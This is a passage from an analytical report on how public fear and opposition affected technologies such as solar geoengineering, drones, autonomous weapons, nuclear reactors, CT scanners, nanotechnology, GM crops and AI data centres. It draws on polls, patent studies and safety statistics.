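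Funding for solar geoengineering later grew. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a £57 million programme of 21 projects, five of which included outdoor experiments. It required researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before each experiment. That October, Stardust raised $60 million to develop particles for the stratosphere, bringing its total funding to $75 million. It had not yet revealed what the particles were made of.

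There is little sign that these projects took over the work that Harvard gave up. The British agency funds different experiments, and rising temperatures would probably have attracted new money anyway. But the cancellation may have changed who leads the field. SCoPEx had an independent advisory committee and planned to publish its results, and opponents could pressure a university that cared about its reputation. They have much less leverage over a private company with a secret material.

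### Why one pause ended and the other lasted

Recombinant DNA quickly offered something people wanted. Within four years of the moratorium, bacteria were making human insulin, an alternative to the pig and cattle insulin that diabetics had been using. Scientists could also win prizes and found companies. Given these rewards, Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have followed the rules for so long if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. Solar geoengineering has had few supporters with much to gain from the next experiment, because nobody can sell a cooler planet to individual customers.

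The two fields also differed in who could stop the research. NIH wrote the rules for recombinant DNA and wanted the research to succeed. Cambridge's council was less friendly, but it could block work only in its own city, and it appointed a board that had to reach a conclusion. In solar geoengineering, SCoPEx depended on a Swedish launch company, and the Alameda test depended on a city that would bear any risk and gain almost nothing. Neither the company nor the city had a reason to look for conditions under which the work could continue.

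Laboratories could contain the feared harm from recombinant DNA, and experiments could show how likely it was, for example by feeding weakened bacteria to animals and counting how many bacteria survived. Outdoor geoengineering tests cannot be contained in a laboratory, but that does not explain why they met more resistance, because the Swedish flight would have released nothing and the spray at Alameda was sea salt.

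Opponents mostly feared what might happen if the research succeeded. Duncan McLaren (2023) notes in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering* that governments might relax their efforts to cut emissions, countries might fight over the weather, and temperatures might jump if somebody suddenly stopped the spraying. Releasing a kilogram of chalk dust would not test any of these dangers, so even a harmless experiment would not have reassured the critics. McLaren argues that the decision to expand research is a risk that the public should help judge, because it could affect emissions long before anyone uses the technology.

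Scientists disagreed in both fields, so disagreement alone cannot explain the different outcomes. In the 1970s Time's *Doomsday* reported that Watson was calling his critics "kooks" and "incompetents", though one of them, George Wald, was a Nobel laureate like him. But most molecular biologists wanted the research to continue and argued about the conditions, and their disagreements shrank as evidence came in. Many climate researchers reject outdoor tests of solar geoengineering under any conditions. Hundreds of academics have signed a call, first published in 2022, for governments to ban such tests and refuse to fund the technology, while more than a hundred other scientists have signed a letter supporting research. A city council that wants to refuse a test can therefore find respected scientists who agree.

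## Military and police buyers: drones

Armies and police forces use public money to buy drones, which are aircraft with no crew on board. Voters who dislike a drone have to persuade a minister, a legislature or a mayor to cancel the order, since they can't refuse to buy it themselves. The drone's main rival is the crewed aircraft, which does many of the same jobs but puts a pilot at risk.

### American polls on drone strikes

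The United States has had armed drones since 2001, but pollsters first asked Americans about drone strikes in 2011. Most polls have found more support than opposition. In March 2013, 65% told Gallup that the government should use drones against suspected terrorists in other countries, although only 41% agreed if the suspects were American citizens. In 2015, Pew Research Center found that 58% approved of drone strikes.

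The political scientist Sarah Kreps suspected that the wording of the questions was inflating these figures. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, she points out that pollsters tended to adopt the government's description of the targets. One poll asked about killing "high-level terrorism suspects", without mentioning that a strike might hit someone else. In a 2014 experiment, Kreps varied what people read about the targets, civilian deaths and the legal authority for the strikes. About 52% supported strikes when the question raised no doubts. Support fell to between 27% and 29% when the question mentioned the risk to civilians or doubts about whether the targets were fighters. Doubts about legal authority had no clear effect.

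The experiment shows only what could change people's minds. Approval in ordinary polls stayed above half even though news organisations had reported civilian deaths for years. People in an experiment answer just after reading a warning, whereas voters may have missed such a warning, forgotten it or heard a minister deny it.

Drones also spare the attacker's own soldiers, and in the United States this seems to have made them more popular. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book of American experiments, found more support for drone strikes than for sending ground troops. The evidence from Europe is weaker. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, asked 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about a fictional attack on al-Qaeda bases. Participants rated both the plan and the likelihood of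 losing soldiers from 1 to 7:

| Version of the plan | Support for the attack | Likelihood of losing soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with a reminder that no soldiers would be at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

People understood that drones were safer for soldiers, but this hardly affected their support. A warning about civilian casualties lowered support more, by 0.27 standard deviations. Alparone and colleagues describe this as a fall of more than one point, but 0.27 standard deviations would be about 0.6 points.

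### Approval and the American drone fleet

The United States began arming drones ten years before anyone polled the public about strikes, so public approval can't explain that decision. Approval may have helped the programme continue, though. Wars often become unpopular as soldiers die, which puts pressure on members of Congress to cut funding. The drone programme created little of this pressure because no American pilots died in it and most of the public supported it, so the armed forces and the CIA could keep ordering aircraft. They also needed a reason to buy them, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan provided one because commanders wanted cameras that could watch a road all day.

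Drones certainly gained on crewed aircraft in those years. According to the US Congressional Research Service, they rose from 5% of American military aircraft in 2005 to 31% by 2012, so that

relative pace = (31 ÷ 5) ÷ (69 ÷ 95) ≈ 8.5

That ratio counts aircraft, and most of the drones were small enough to launch by hand. It is a poor guide to spending, since about 92% of what the Pentagon spent on new aircraft still went to crewed ones.

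No studies seem to link public opinion about drones to patents, research budgets or orders. The experiments measure support for particular strikes, and studies of how drones spread mostly count the countries that own them. The study on clean cars would be hard to repeat for military drones, because a maker may depend on one ministry with a partly secret budget.

### Germany's eight-year debate

Germany is the clearest case of a democracy that hesitated to arm its drones. Its armed forces had flown unarmed drones in Afghanistan since 2010, and in 2014 a parliamentary committee held a hearing on arming them. In the debate that followed, only the Greens and the Left Party objected at first, according to *Heron TP in Israel German government arms its drones* (2022). In June 2018 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, agreed to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can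 carry missiles. The defence minister had wanted it since early 2016, according to DW's *German MPs approve leasing arms-capable drones* (2018).

The Social Democrats (SPD), who governed as junior partners to the Christian Democrats, insisted on settling the legal and ethical questions before Germany bought any missiles. Soldiers told a hearing that with unarmed drones they could only watch an attack on their camp. Critics replied that no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014. In late 2020 the SPD withdrew its support, and its finance minister, Olaf Scholz, did not pass the purchase on to the committees. That December, the liberal Free Democrats' parliamentary group proposed arming the drones quickly (FDP-Fraktion, 2020).

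Masuhr and Schaal (2026), in *Die Einschläge kommen näher*, report that more Germans favoured armed drones than opposed them even before 2022. The obstacle to buying them was a governing party that could veto the purchase and had many opponents of armed drones among its members and allies.

On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the budget committee approved about €152 million for 140 of the missiles, 60 of them for training. The SPD, with Scholz now chancellor, made the request with its coalition partners, the Greens and the Free Democrats. Frei (2022), in *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the opposition Christian Democrats but mocked the SPD's change of mind. The committee met in private, and there seems to be no public record of how each party voted.

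The change of government probably mattered more to the purchase than the invasion, which the defence ministry cited as its justification. The coalition had promised in November 2021, three months before the war, to allow armed drones. The war made the decision easier to defend and may have sped it up.

Opponents won conditions on armed use. Parliament must approve it separately for each mission, crews must work from the area of operations, and the rules forbid "targeted killings". It is doubtful that opponents also delayed the weapon by eight years. The SPD's refusal in 2020 accounts for about 16 months of the delay. A court case over the tender took up part of the earlier period, and for most of the debate Germany had no drone large enough to arm.

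Aviation rules were a separate problem. Germany bases its Heron TPs in Israel because they are not cleared to fly in German airspace. In 2013 it abandoned the Euro Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, after spending more than €500 million, mainly because certifying it for European airspace would have cost too much. The Euro Hawk suffered a worse setback than the armed Heron TP, even though people were protesting against the armed drone.

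Germany has since bought far more. In February 2026 the budget committee approved €540 million of attack drones, which explode on hitting their target, from the German companies Helsing and Stark Defence. According to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), the armed forces plan to acquire tens of thousands. Investors had founded Helsing in 2021, while the SPD was still blocking missiles for the Heron TP, so the debate did not keep money out of German military technology altogether. In *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026), the campaign group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst recalls demonstrating with quilts in memory of children killed by American drones and says that this had no lasting effect on policy.

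### Production in other countries

The German debate probably had almost no effect on drone development worldwide. Israel had already designed the Heron TP, and its manufacturer had other customers. The delay postponed an order for missiles, and a German laboratory would have done little of the work.

Meanwhile, armed drones were spreading quickly to other countries. Alparone and colleagues list only three countries that had them by 2008: the United States, Israel and Britain. Another fifteen had acquired them by 2016, and more than half of those had carried out strikes. China, Turkey and Iran became suppliers, and they gained customers that the United States had turned down under its own export restrictions. Arms control, rather than public opinion, displaced these sales.

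European buyers could also go elsewhere. Poland ordered 24 Bayraktar TB2 drones from Turkey in 2021, while Germany leased five Heron TPs. In 2012, Polish officials had discussed replacing their ageing Su-22 fighters with drones, partly because they expected drones to be cheaper, so at least one government treated drones and fighters as direct rivals. Ukraine has built millions of small drones since Russia's invasion. Being under attack gives a country a much stronger motive to develop weapons than German public opinion could create or remove.

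### Police drones

Americans who accepted drone strikes abroad were warier of drones at home. *Aerial Drones Domestic Surveillance and Public Opinion of Adults in the US* cites a 2014 survey in which 72% were very concerned about drones watching people around their homes, but only 26% were very concerned about drones watching people in public places. Forty-eight percent supported using drones to watch for crimes such as street drug dealing.

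Local opposition sometimes stopped or delayed police drone programmes. Seattle's police had bought two small drones with a federal grant, but the mayor cancelled the programme in February 2013 after residents protested at public meetings. The next year the city gave both drones to the Los Angeles police. Protesters objected there too, and Los Angeles did not approve a trial of police drones until 2017. In 2013 Virginia imposed a two-year moratorium on most police drones, and Florida began requiring a warrant for most drone surveillance.

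Police adopted drones despite these measures. Researchers at Bard College counted at least 910 police, fire and other public safety agencies with drones in 2018 and 1,578 in 2020. Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones ahead of officers to emergency calls in 2018. Small forces that could not afford a helicopter could buy a drone for a few thousand dollars.

Federal aviation rules probably delayed early adoption more than privacy campaigns did. Until 2016, a police force generally needed special authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a drone, and companies needed individual exemptions. *Public Attitudes about Aerial Drone Activities* (Miethe, Lieberman and colleagues) notes that the government had designated test sites in six states to identify safety problems. In August 2016, the FAA let anyone who passed a test fly a small drone for work, within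 limits on height and distance. Adoption was rapid over the next few years, but drones were also becoming cheaper and easier to fly.

The FAA's rules applied in every state but privacy laws differed, so researchers could separate their effects by comparing police adoption of drones in Virginia and neighbouring states before and after Virginia's moratorium. No such study seems to exist, and the effect might be small because few police forces anywhere could fly drones easily in 2013–2015. Manufacturers would have felt little effect either way, since hobbyists, film-makers and farmers were buying the same machines.

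### Weapons that choose their own targets

Most military drones have a human operator who decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without one. Opponents have campaigned to ban these "killer robots" since before armies used them widely. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter reports that a majority of Americans in her 2013 survey, including a majority of military personnel, opposed these weapons.

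Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of her question with added context. Opposition weakened when people read that autonomous weapons would be more useful than the alternatives. In a lecture covered by The Colgate Maroon-News, Horowitz said that moral qualms also faded when people heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. The first result is less informative than it looks because the question states that the weapons work well, which is disputed. Governments can easily make the claim about adversaries, and it may well be true.

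A newer poll supports the finding about rivals. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that in 2025, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. If other countries developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it, with strong support roughly doubling to 25%.

Other work shows that some opposition is harder to shift. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no difference. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military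 uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular everywhere, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

Question wording matters in Germany too. Masuhr and Schaal found in late 2025 that 41% of Germans rejected AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and 27% approved. When the question specified that the machine would decide to kill, rejection rose and approval fell by about ten points each. Yet 76% agreed that protecting soldiers' lives should come before concerns about autonomous systems, while 87% wanted humans to keep control. A government could cite these answers to support quite different weapons.

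Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (February 2026) found that 49% of Americans wanted their country to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them. Another 21% would deploy them, and only 13% opposed any research. A legislature that followed this poll would keep funding the research, and the weapons might then be ready to deploy if a rival's programme changed the public's mind.

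If Americans accept autonomous weapons because China is building them, and Chinese citizens reason the same way about the United States, each programme weakens public opposition to the other. A treaty could interrupt this, and about three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats support one, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But the United States has opposed a ban and continued its programme. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026.

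## When public fear pays for safety research

After an accident, people who fear a technology may want its owners or the government to make it safer rather than use less of it. This can bring in money for safety work that nobody would have paid for otherwise. The best-documented example is the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors but still operated dozens, which could keep earning money only if the regulator and the public tolerated them.

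### What changed after Three Mile Island

According to Tillement and Borraz's *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima*, until the 1970s designers and operators regarded nuclear plants as inherently safe and thought serious accidents were very unlikely, if not impossible. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew up an action plan to reduce operator error through better training and redesigned control rooms. It also inspected plants more often and made utilities report abnormal events in more detail.

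After the Three Mile Island accident, training grew much faster than the nuclear industry. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that the number of training staff rose eightfold between 1979 and 1989. Utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The number of operating plants rose by 66% in the decade after the accident, so there were about three and a half times as many simulators per plant.

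Engineers also made more use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a chain of failures will lead to a disaster. The NRC had published a large study of this kind in 1975, before the accident, but the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* dates the method's wider use to the 1980s. As *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) explains, engineers build models called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a malfunction and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails, while a fault tree starts with a failure and traces its possible causes.

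Suppose a malfunction forces a reactor to shut down seven times a year. The main cooling then fails once in 1,000 shutdowns, and the backup fails in one of every 100 of those cases. The expected rate of disasters is

7 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.00007 a year

or about one in 14,000 years. Reducing the shutdowns to one a year would make it one in 100,000 years. The calculation assumes that the two cooling systems fail independently, but a single flood could disable both.

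Utilities also created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined. Five years later INPO employed over 400 people and was spending $44 million a year. It inspects plants, accredits training programmes, tells members about faults at other plants and helps them fix recurring ones.

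Companies don't usually pay an outside body to find fault with their work, but the nuclear utilities paid INPO to do so because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees called his 1996 history of the arrangement *Hostages of Each Other*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes INPO as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the industry's mutual insurer now uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums, so a poor result can also cost a utility money.

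### Did the reactors become safer?

Meltdowns are too rare to show a trend, so David and colleagues studied unplanned outages at 47 plants that had opened before 1976. Most of these outages began with a "scram", a rapid shutdown of the reactor. A scram at high power puts great strain on the equipment, which can lead to further failures. Their data imply these averages:

| Unplanned outages per plant per year | 1976–1979 | 1980–1985 | 1986–1991 |
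|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Equipment failure | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Operator error | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Outages from operator error fell by about four-fifths and those from equipment failure by about two-thirds, as one would expect if the training worked. But operators had caused few of the outages, so most of the improvement came from more reliable equipment.

Part of the early fall is misleading, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident and a reactor that is switched off can't have an unplanned outage. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk while a reactor was running:

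risk on day t = baseline risk on day t × exp(a + bx)

Here *a* has a separate value for each plant in each period, and *x* covers other influences, such as the time since the last refuelling. If a plant's *a* falls by 0.7, its risk halves. On this measure, most of the improvement came after 1985, at least six years after the accident. It was concentrated in the plants that had been the most troublesome, and most of the others showed no significant change.

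This delay is plausible because it takes years to build simulators and retrain staff, and because the NRC's closer monitoring in the late 1980s led to long shutdowns at several plants it considered unsafe. But there is no comparison group of plants that the accident didn't affect. Utilities might have reduced outages anyway, because they have to buy replacement electricity whenever a reactor stops. The owner of Three Mile Island had also lost billions of dollars, which would have alarmed other utilities even if the public had stayed calm. The worst plants' records were probably due in part to bad luck and would have improved a little without any reform.

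Plant safety continued to improve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that unplanned shutdowns fell from about 530 in 1985 to roughly a tenth of that in 2007, and that workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. Safety work also seems to have partly paid for itself. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, American plants could supply about 82% of their maximum output by 1997, nearly 20 percentage points more than in 1980.

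Success on these measures doesn't guarantee that a plant is safe. In 1989 INPO's president wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that pressure from regulators and the public to reduce scrams and outages could itself lead to unsafe practices. An operator worried about the plant's statistics might hesitate to shut down a reactor that needs it. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the American watchdog group Project on Government Oversight complained that some safety issues the NRC itself had given high priority had stayed open for nearly 20 years. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that nuclear incidents and accidents have become less frequent since the 1970s, but predicts that serious ones will recur. It adds that taxpayers usually bear most of the cost of an accident, which weakens the owners' incentive to prevent one.

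### Fewer reactor patents

Existing reactors ran more reliably, but engineers were inventing less. In *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?*, Berthélemy (2012) counted 7,999 patent applications on conventional reactors in twelve rich countries between 1974 and 2008. Applications fell from 371 in 1984 to 82 in 2005.

Berthélemy estimated how patents varied with research budgets, new construction, inspections and the capacity of reactors that companies abandoned during construction. Of the 237 reactors started in these countries, 51 were never finished, including 41 in the United States. Cancellations were associated with fewer patents. According to the estimates, the first 1,000-megawatt reactor abandoned in a year reduces a country's patents that year by about a third, but the second reduces them by only another 4%. This odd pattern comes from the formula Berthélemy chose,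 so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

Berthélemy treats reactor cancellations as a sign of the political reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But American utilities also cancelled reactors because demand for electricity had slowed, and slower demand would also have given inventors less reason to work on reactors.

Inspections had the opposite effect. The estimates imply that inspecting the average reactor twice a year instead of once would lead to about 21% more patents, perhaps because companies looked for ways to meet the safety rules. It is unclear whether these were important inventions. When Berthélemy gave more weight to patents that later patents cited, the effect of inspections was negative in the main results but positive in most of the checks.

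Berthélemy did not separate safety patents from the rest, so a patent for a cheaper pump counts the same as one for a safer pump, and the study can't show how accidents affected safety inventions. Berthélemy suggested identifying safety patents by searching their summaries for keywords, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Cerna's *Economics of Nuclear Power* discloses that EDF, the company that runs France's reactors, funded the research programme. EDF would presumably welcome the finding that cancellations harm innovation, but perhaps not the one about inspections.

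Governments also spent less on research. *Government R&D and green technology spillovers* (Orsatti, 2023) treats Chernobyl as a natural experiment because it pushed governments to cut their energy research budgets. In Berthélemy's data, public spending on reactor research fell from nearly $2 billion in 1985 to about $300 million in 2003. Cheaper oil after 1985 probably contributed by making all alternatives to oil less urgent.

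### A scare over medical scanners

A study of CT scanners distinguished inventions that improve safety from other inventions. The scanners combine many X-ray images into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that wrong settings had exposed more than 200 patients to up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. News organisations covered this and similar accidents widely.

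*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on limiting or monitoring radiation with other patents on the same kinds of equipment. After the scandal, the safety patents more than doubled relative to the others. The scandal might also have discouraged the other patents, which would exaggerate the difference, but the result held up with comparison groups that the news was less likely to have affected. Manufacturers also submitted more new radiation devices to the American regulator, especially ones with prominent safety features.

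Some of the inventions were simple, such as warnings when a dose was too high. Others revived an old method of building the image, which was slower and gave poorer pictures but needed far less radiation. Doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, but hospitals replaced their CT machines more often, so manufacturers had customers for safer models.

A scare may change the total amount of research as well as shift it towards safety. Galasso and Luo's theory suggests that the total will probably rise if existing products are much less safe than they could be. If they are already about as safe as science allows, the loss of research on riskier products will outweigh the gain in safety research.

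### Nanotechnology: paying before a backlash

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where familiar materials can behave in unusual ways. A substance that is harmless in large pieces might be toxic as very small particles. American officials began funding research on these dangers before any major accident or public campaign.

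In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin told a committee of the US House of Representatives that nanotechnology could suffer a backlash like the one against GM crops, and called for early research on its risks. Later that year Congress passed a law requiring the national nanotechnology programme to consider environmental and social concerns. Colvin's testimony alone doesn't prove that fear of another GM dispute was the main motive, but officials clearly had the industry's prospects in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) lists concerns about health, safety and the environment among the potential barriers to selling products.

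Most of the public was not worried about nanotechnology. In American polls from the late 2000s, about seven in ten people said they had heard little or nothing about it. Officials and scientists were therefore responding mainly to a public reaction they expected, and to a real scientific question about safety. In 2008, for example, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes could cause asbestos-like damage in mice.

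Spending on health and environmental research grew from $35 million in 2005 to about $100 million a year in 2014–2016, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Nanotechnology 101*. Its share of the budget rose as well, then fell:

| Fiscal year | Share of the US nanotechnology budget | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3.7% | – |
| 2017 (request) | Nearly 10% | – |
| 2024 | 2.4% | $53.9 million of $2,248 million |
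| 2025 (estimate) | 2.3% | $49.1 million of $2,122 million |
| 2026 (request) | 1.1% | $15.5 million of $1,449 million |

According to EHS Today's *Official*, the 2006 share comes from a National Research Council review that criticised that share as too small. The figures from 2024 onwards come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

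The fall from nearly 10% looks steeper than it was. The 2017 share includes related work in other nanotechnology programmes, whereas the later figures cover only a category called "responsible development". Even so, $53.9 million is little more than half of what agencies were spending ten years earlier. The 2026 request would cut this category by 68% and the rest of the nanotechnology budget by 31%, so by the formula for relative pace

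(15.5 ÷ 49.1) ÷ (1,433.6 ÷ 2,073.3) ≈ 0.46

The president's budget request would cut safety funding to less than half its previous level relative to other nanotechnology funding. Some decline makes sense once researchers have answered the basic questions, but this administration was cutting research in general. The public had so little interest in nanotechnology that the president had little to lose by cutting its safety research.

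### GM crops: reassuring results and little effect

Europe spent heavily on GM safety research before and after the public turned against GM food. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) covers 50 projects that received about €200 million in grants between 2001 and 2010. That brought the total since 1982 to more than €300 million. Spending rose from roughly €5 million a year before 2001 to €20 million a year afterwards, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. The Commission says it launched many of the projects to address public concerns.

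Researchers studied whether genes from GM crops spread to wild plants, whether crops that produce insecticide harmed insects other than pests, and how to test GM food for unexpected changes. The European Commission's main conclusion from more than 130 projects was that GM organisms "are not per se more risky" than conventional plant breeding. A particular GM crop could still be harmful, so the EU still assesses each one.

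The results seem to have had little effect on public opinion. Support for GM food was generally lower in 2010 than in 1999, even though the Commission had published an overview of its earlier safety research in 2001. Support might have fallen further without that research, but the research didn't restore confidence. Feeding studies couldn't settle complaints that GM food was unlabelled or unnatural.

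Governments did not follow the findings closely either. In 2015 the EU let member countries ban the growing of approved GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. The EU's 2026 law on gene editing fits the research better because it treats some edited plants like conventional ones.

### When fear buys useful safety work

Safety money was most clearly useful for reactors and CT scanners. Four differences from nanotechnology and GM crops may explain why:

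| | Reactors | CT scanners | Nanotechnology | GM crops in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A meltdown had happened | Overdoses had happened | Possible, and different for each material | No general hazard found |
| Who had to act | The NRC and the utilities | Hospitals and manufacturers | Several agencies, each with its own budget | The Commission and national regulators |
| Measure of success | Unplanned outages, workers' radiation exposure | Radiation dose | No single measure | No result that critics agreed would be enough |
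| Industry's ability to pay | Existing plants kept selling power | Hospitals kept buying machines | Many products were still in development | Companies were leaving |

Four cases can't show which of these advantages mattered most, especially as reactors and scanners had all four. A regulator with a duty to act was not enough by itself, since GM crops had one too. A clear measure of success probably helps because engineers know what to improve and funders can tell whether the engineers have succeeded. Biologists who designed weakened bacteria in the 1970s had a similar measure, because they could count how many bacteria survived.

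An industry also has to survive long enough to use the safety work. American utilities had little reason to pay for safer designs once they stopped ordering reactors, but they could still benefit from simulators and inspections at plants with decades left to run. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* reports that safety requirements rose worldwide after the accident, while some countries phased out nuclear power. A utility that must close a reactor within a few years will struggle to recover the cost of improving it.

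### Safety or reassurance

Public fear may direct money towards whatever calms people rather than towards the largest risk. The European research on GM crops partly supports this objection. At least four of the 50 projects were mainly about communicating with the public or spreading the results of safety research. Another nine concerned materials, biofuels and other new uses, so the total of €200 million overstates what the Commission spent on studying hazards. But nobody could have been sure that GM crops were generally no riskier than other crops until researchers had looked, and a reassuring result can be worth paying for even if it persuades few people.

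American nanotechnology funding gives weaker support. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studies dangers to workers, who may breathe in particles during manufacturing. It had $10.5 million for nanotechnology work in 2024 and would get nothing for it under the 2026 budget request. Factory workers may face the highest exposures, but most voters never think about them. But the administration was shrinking the whole institute at the time, so we can learn little from the proposed cut about how it ranked the risks of nanotechnology.

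The evidence from reactors and scanners is more favourable. The risk of unplanned outages fell mainly at the plants where it had been highest, which is where a safety expert would have wanted it to fall. The CT scanner scandal began with rare mistakes, but some of the new technology also reduced the dose in ordinary scans. Americans had about 62 million scans in 2006, so even a small dose reduction in each could prevent more harm than eliminating the accidents.

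Public fear can direct money to the wrong technology even when engineers spend it well. Because coal is so much deadlier than nuclear power, filters on coal plants could probably have saved more lives than further improvements to reactors. But air pollution kills people gradually and rarely causes the kind of alarm that followed Three Mile Island.

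## Where public pressure on AI lands

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they have no say over which experiments an AI company runs. They do have some say over data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, because these need land, electricity and permits. Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026, while opinion about AI itself hardly changed.

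### What people want from AI

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 63% said AI was advancing "too quickly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Only 19% told Pew the pace was about right, but another 16% said they were not sure.

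The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gives better evidence that these views are stable, because the centre asked the same questions twice. In both the spring and summer of 2026, about 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance.

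About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. People could agree with both without having to choose between them, so these answers reveal little about their priorities. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first 44%. They favored safety in every country, though in China the difference could be due to chance.

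This preference is much milder than "eight in ten" suggests. It was also weaker among well-educated people with high incomes and professional jobs. If policy follows the affluent more closely than people with middle incomes, as Gilens and Page argued, governments will face somewhat less pressure for safety than the averages imply.

### Opposition to local data centres

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant there when Gallup asked in the same words. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

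Other polls found much less hostility. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a Milltown poll in which 38% would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose it. In the same poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16% opposed one, so some people who would not oppose a data centre nearby still want construction to pause.

Politico's *Poll* (2026) shows the trend better because it has tracked the issue since January. Opposition to a data centre within three miles of respondents' homes rose from 28% to 50% by October.

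| Poll | When in 2026 | Oppose a local data centre | Support one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | January | 28% | 37% |
| Annenberg | February–March | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown | Published in June | 34% | 38% |
| Annenberg | June–July | 61% | 14% |
| Politico | October | 50% | – |

The figures in the column come from different pollsters, so reading them as a single trend would wrongly suggest that opposition doubled and then halved. Part of the gap between pollsters comes from the answers they offered. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Among those who took a side in its first survey, 70% were opposed (49 ÷ 70), almost the same as Gallup's result. This doesn't explain the low figures from Politico and Milltown, where supporters outnumbered opponents. But the rise in opposition is much more certain than its level, because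 both pollsters that repeated their question found a large increase.

### Is it the building or the AI?

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and electricity. About a fifth mentioned quality-of-life concerns such as traffic, about as many mentioned higher bills or other costs, and few mentioned AI.

The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, found instead that people's view of a data centre depended on what they thought of the AI industry. In its randomised experiment, which compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants, people seemed to judge each of the other facilities on its own merits.

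Annenberg's results fit poorly with the idea that people oppose data centres because they dislike AI. Only 29% of frequent AI users were negative about its effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it, yet 60% of frequent users opposed a local data centre, almost as many as the 64% of non-users. Opposition also rose by 12 points in four months while opinion about AI stayed the same, so growing dislike of AI can't explain the increase. Perhaps existing unease about AI made people receptive once campaigners and candidates started talking about data centres.

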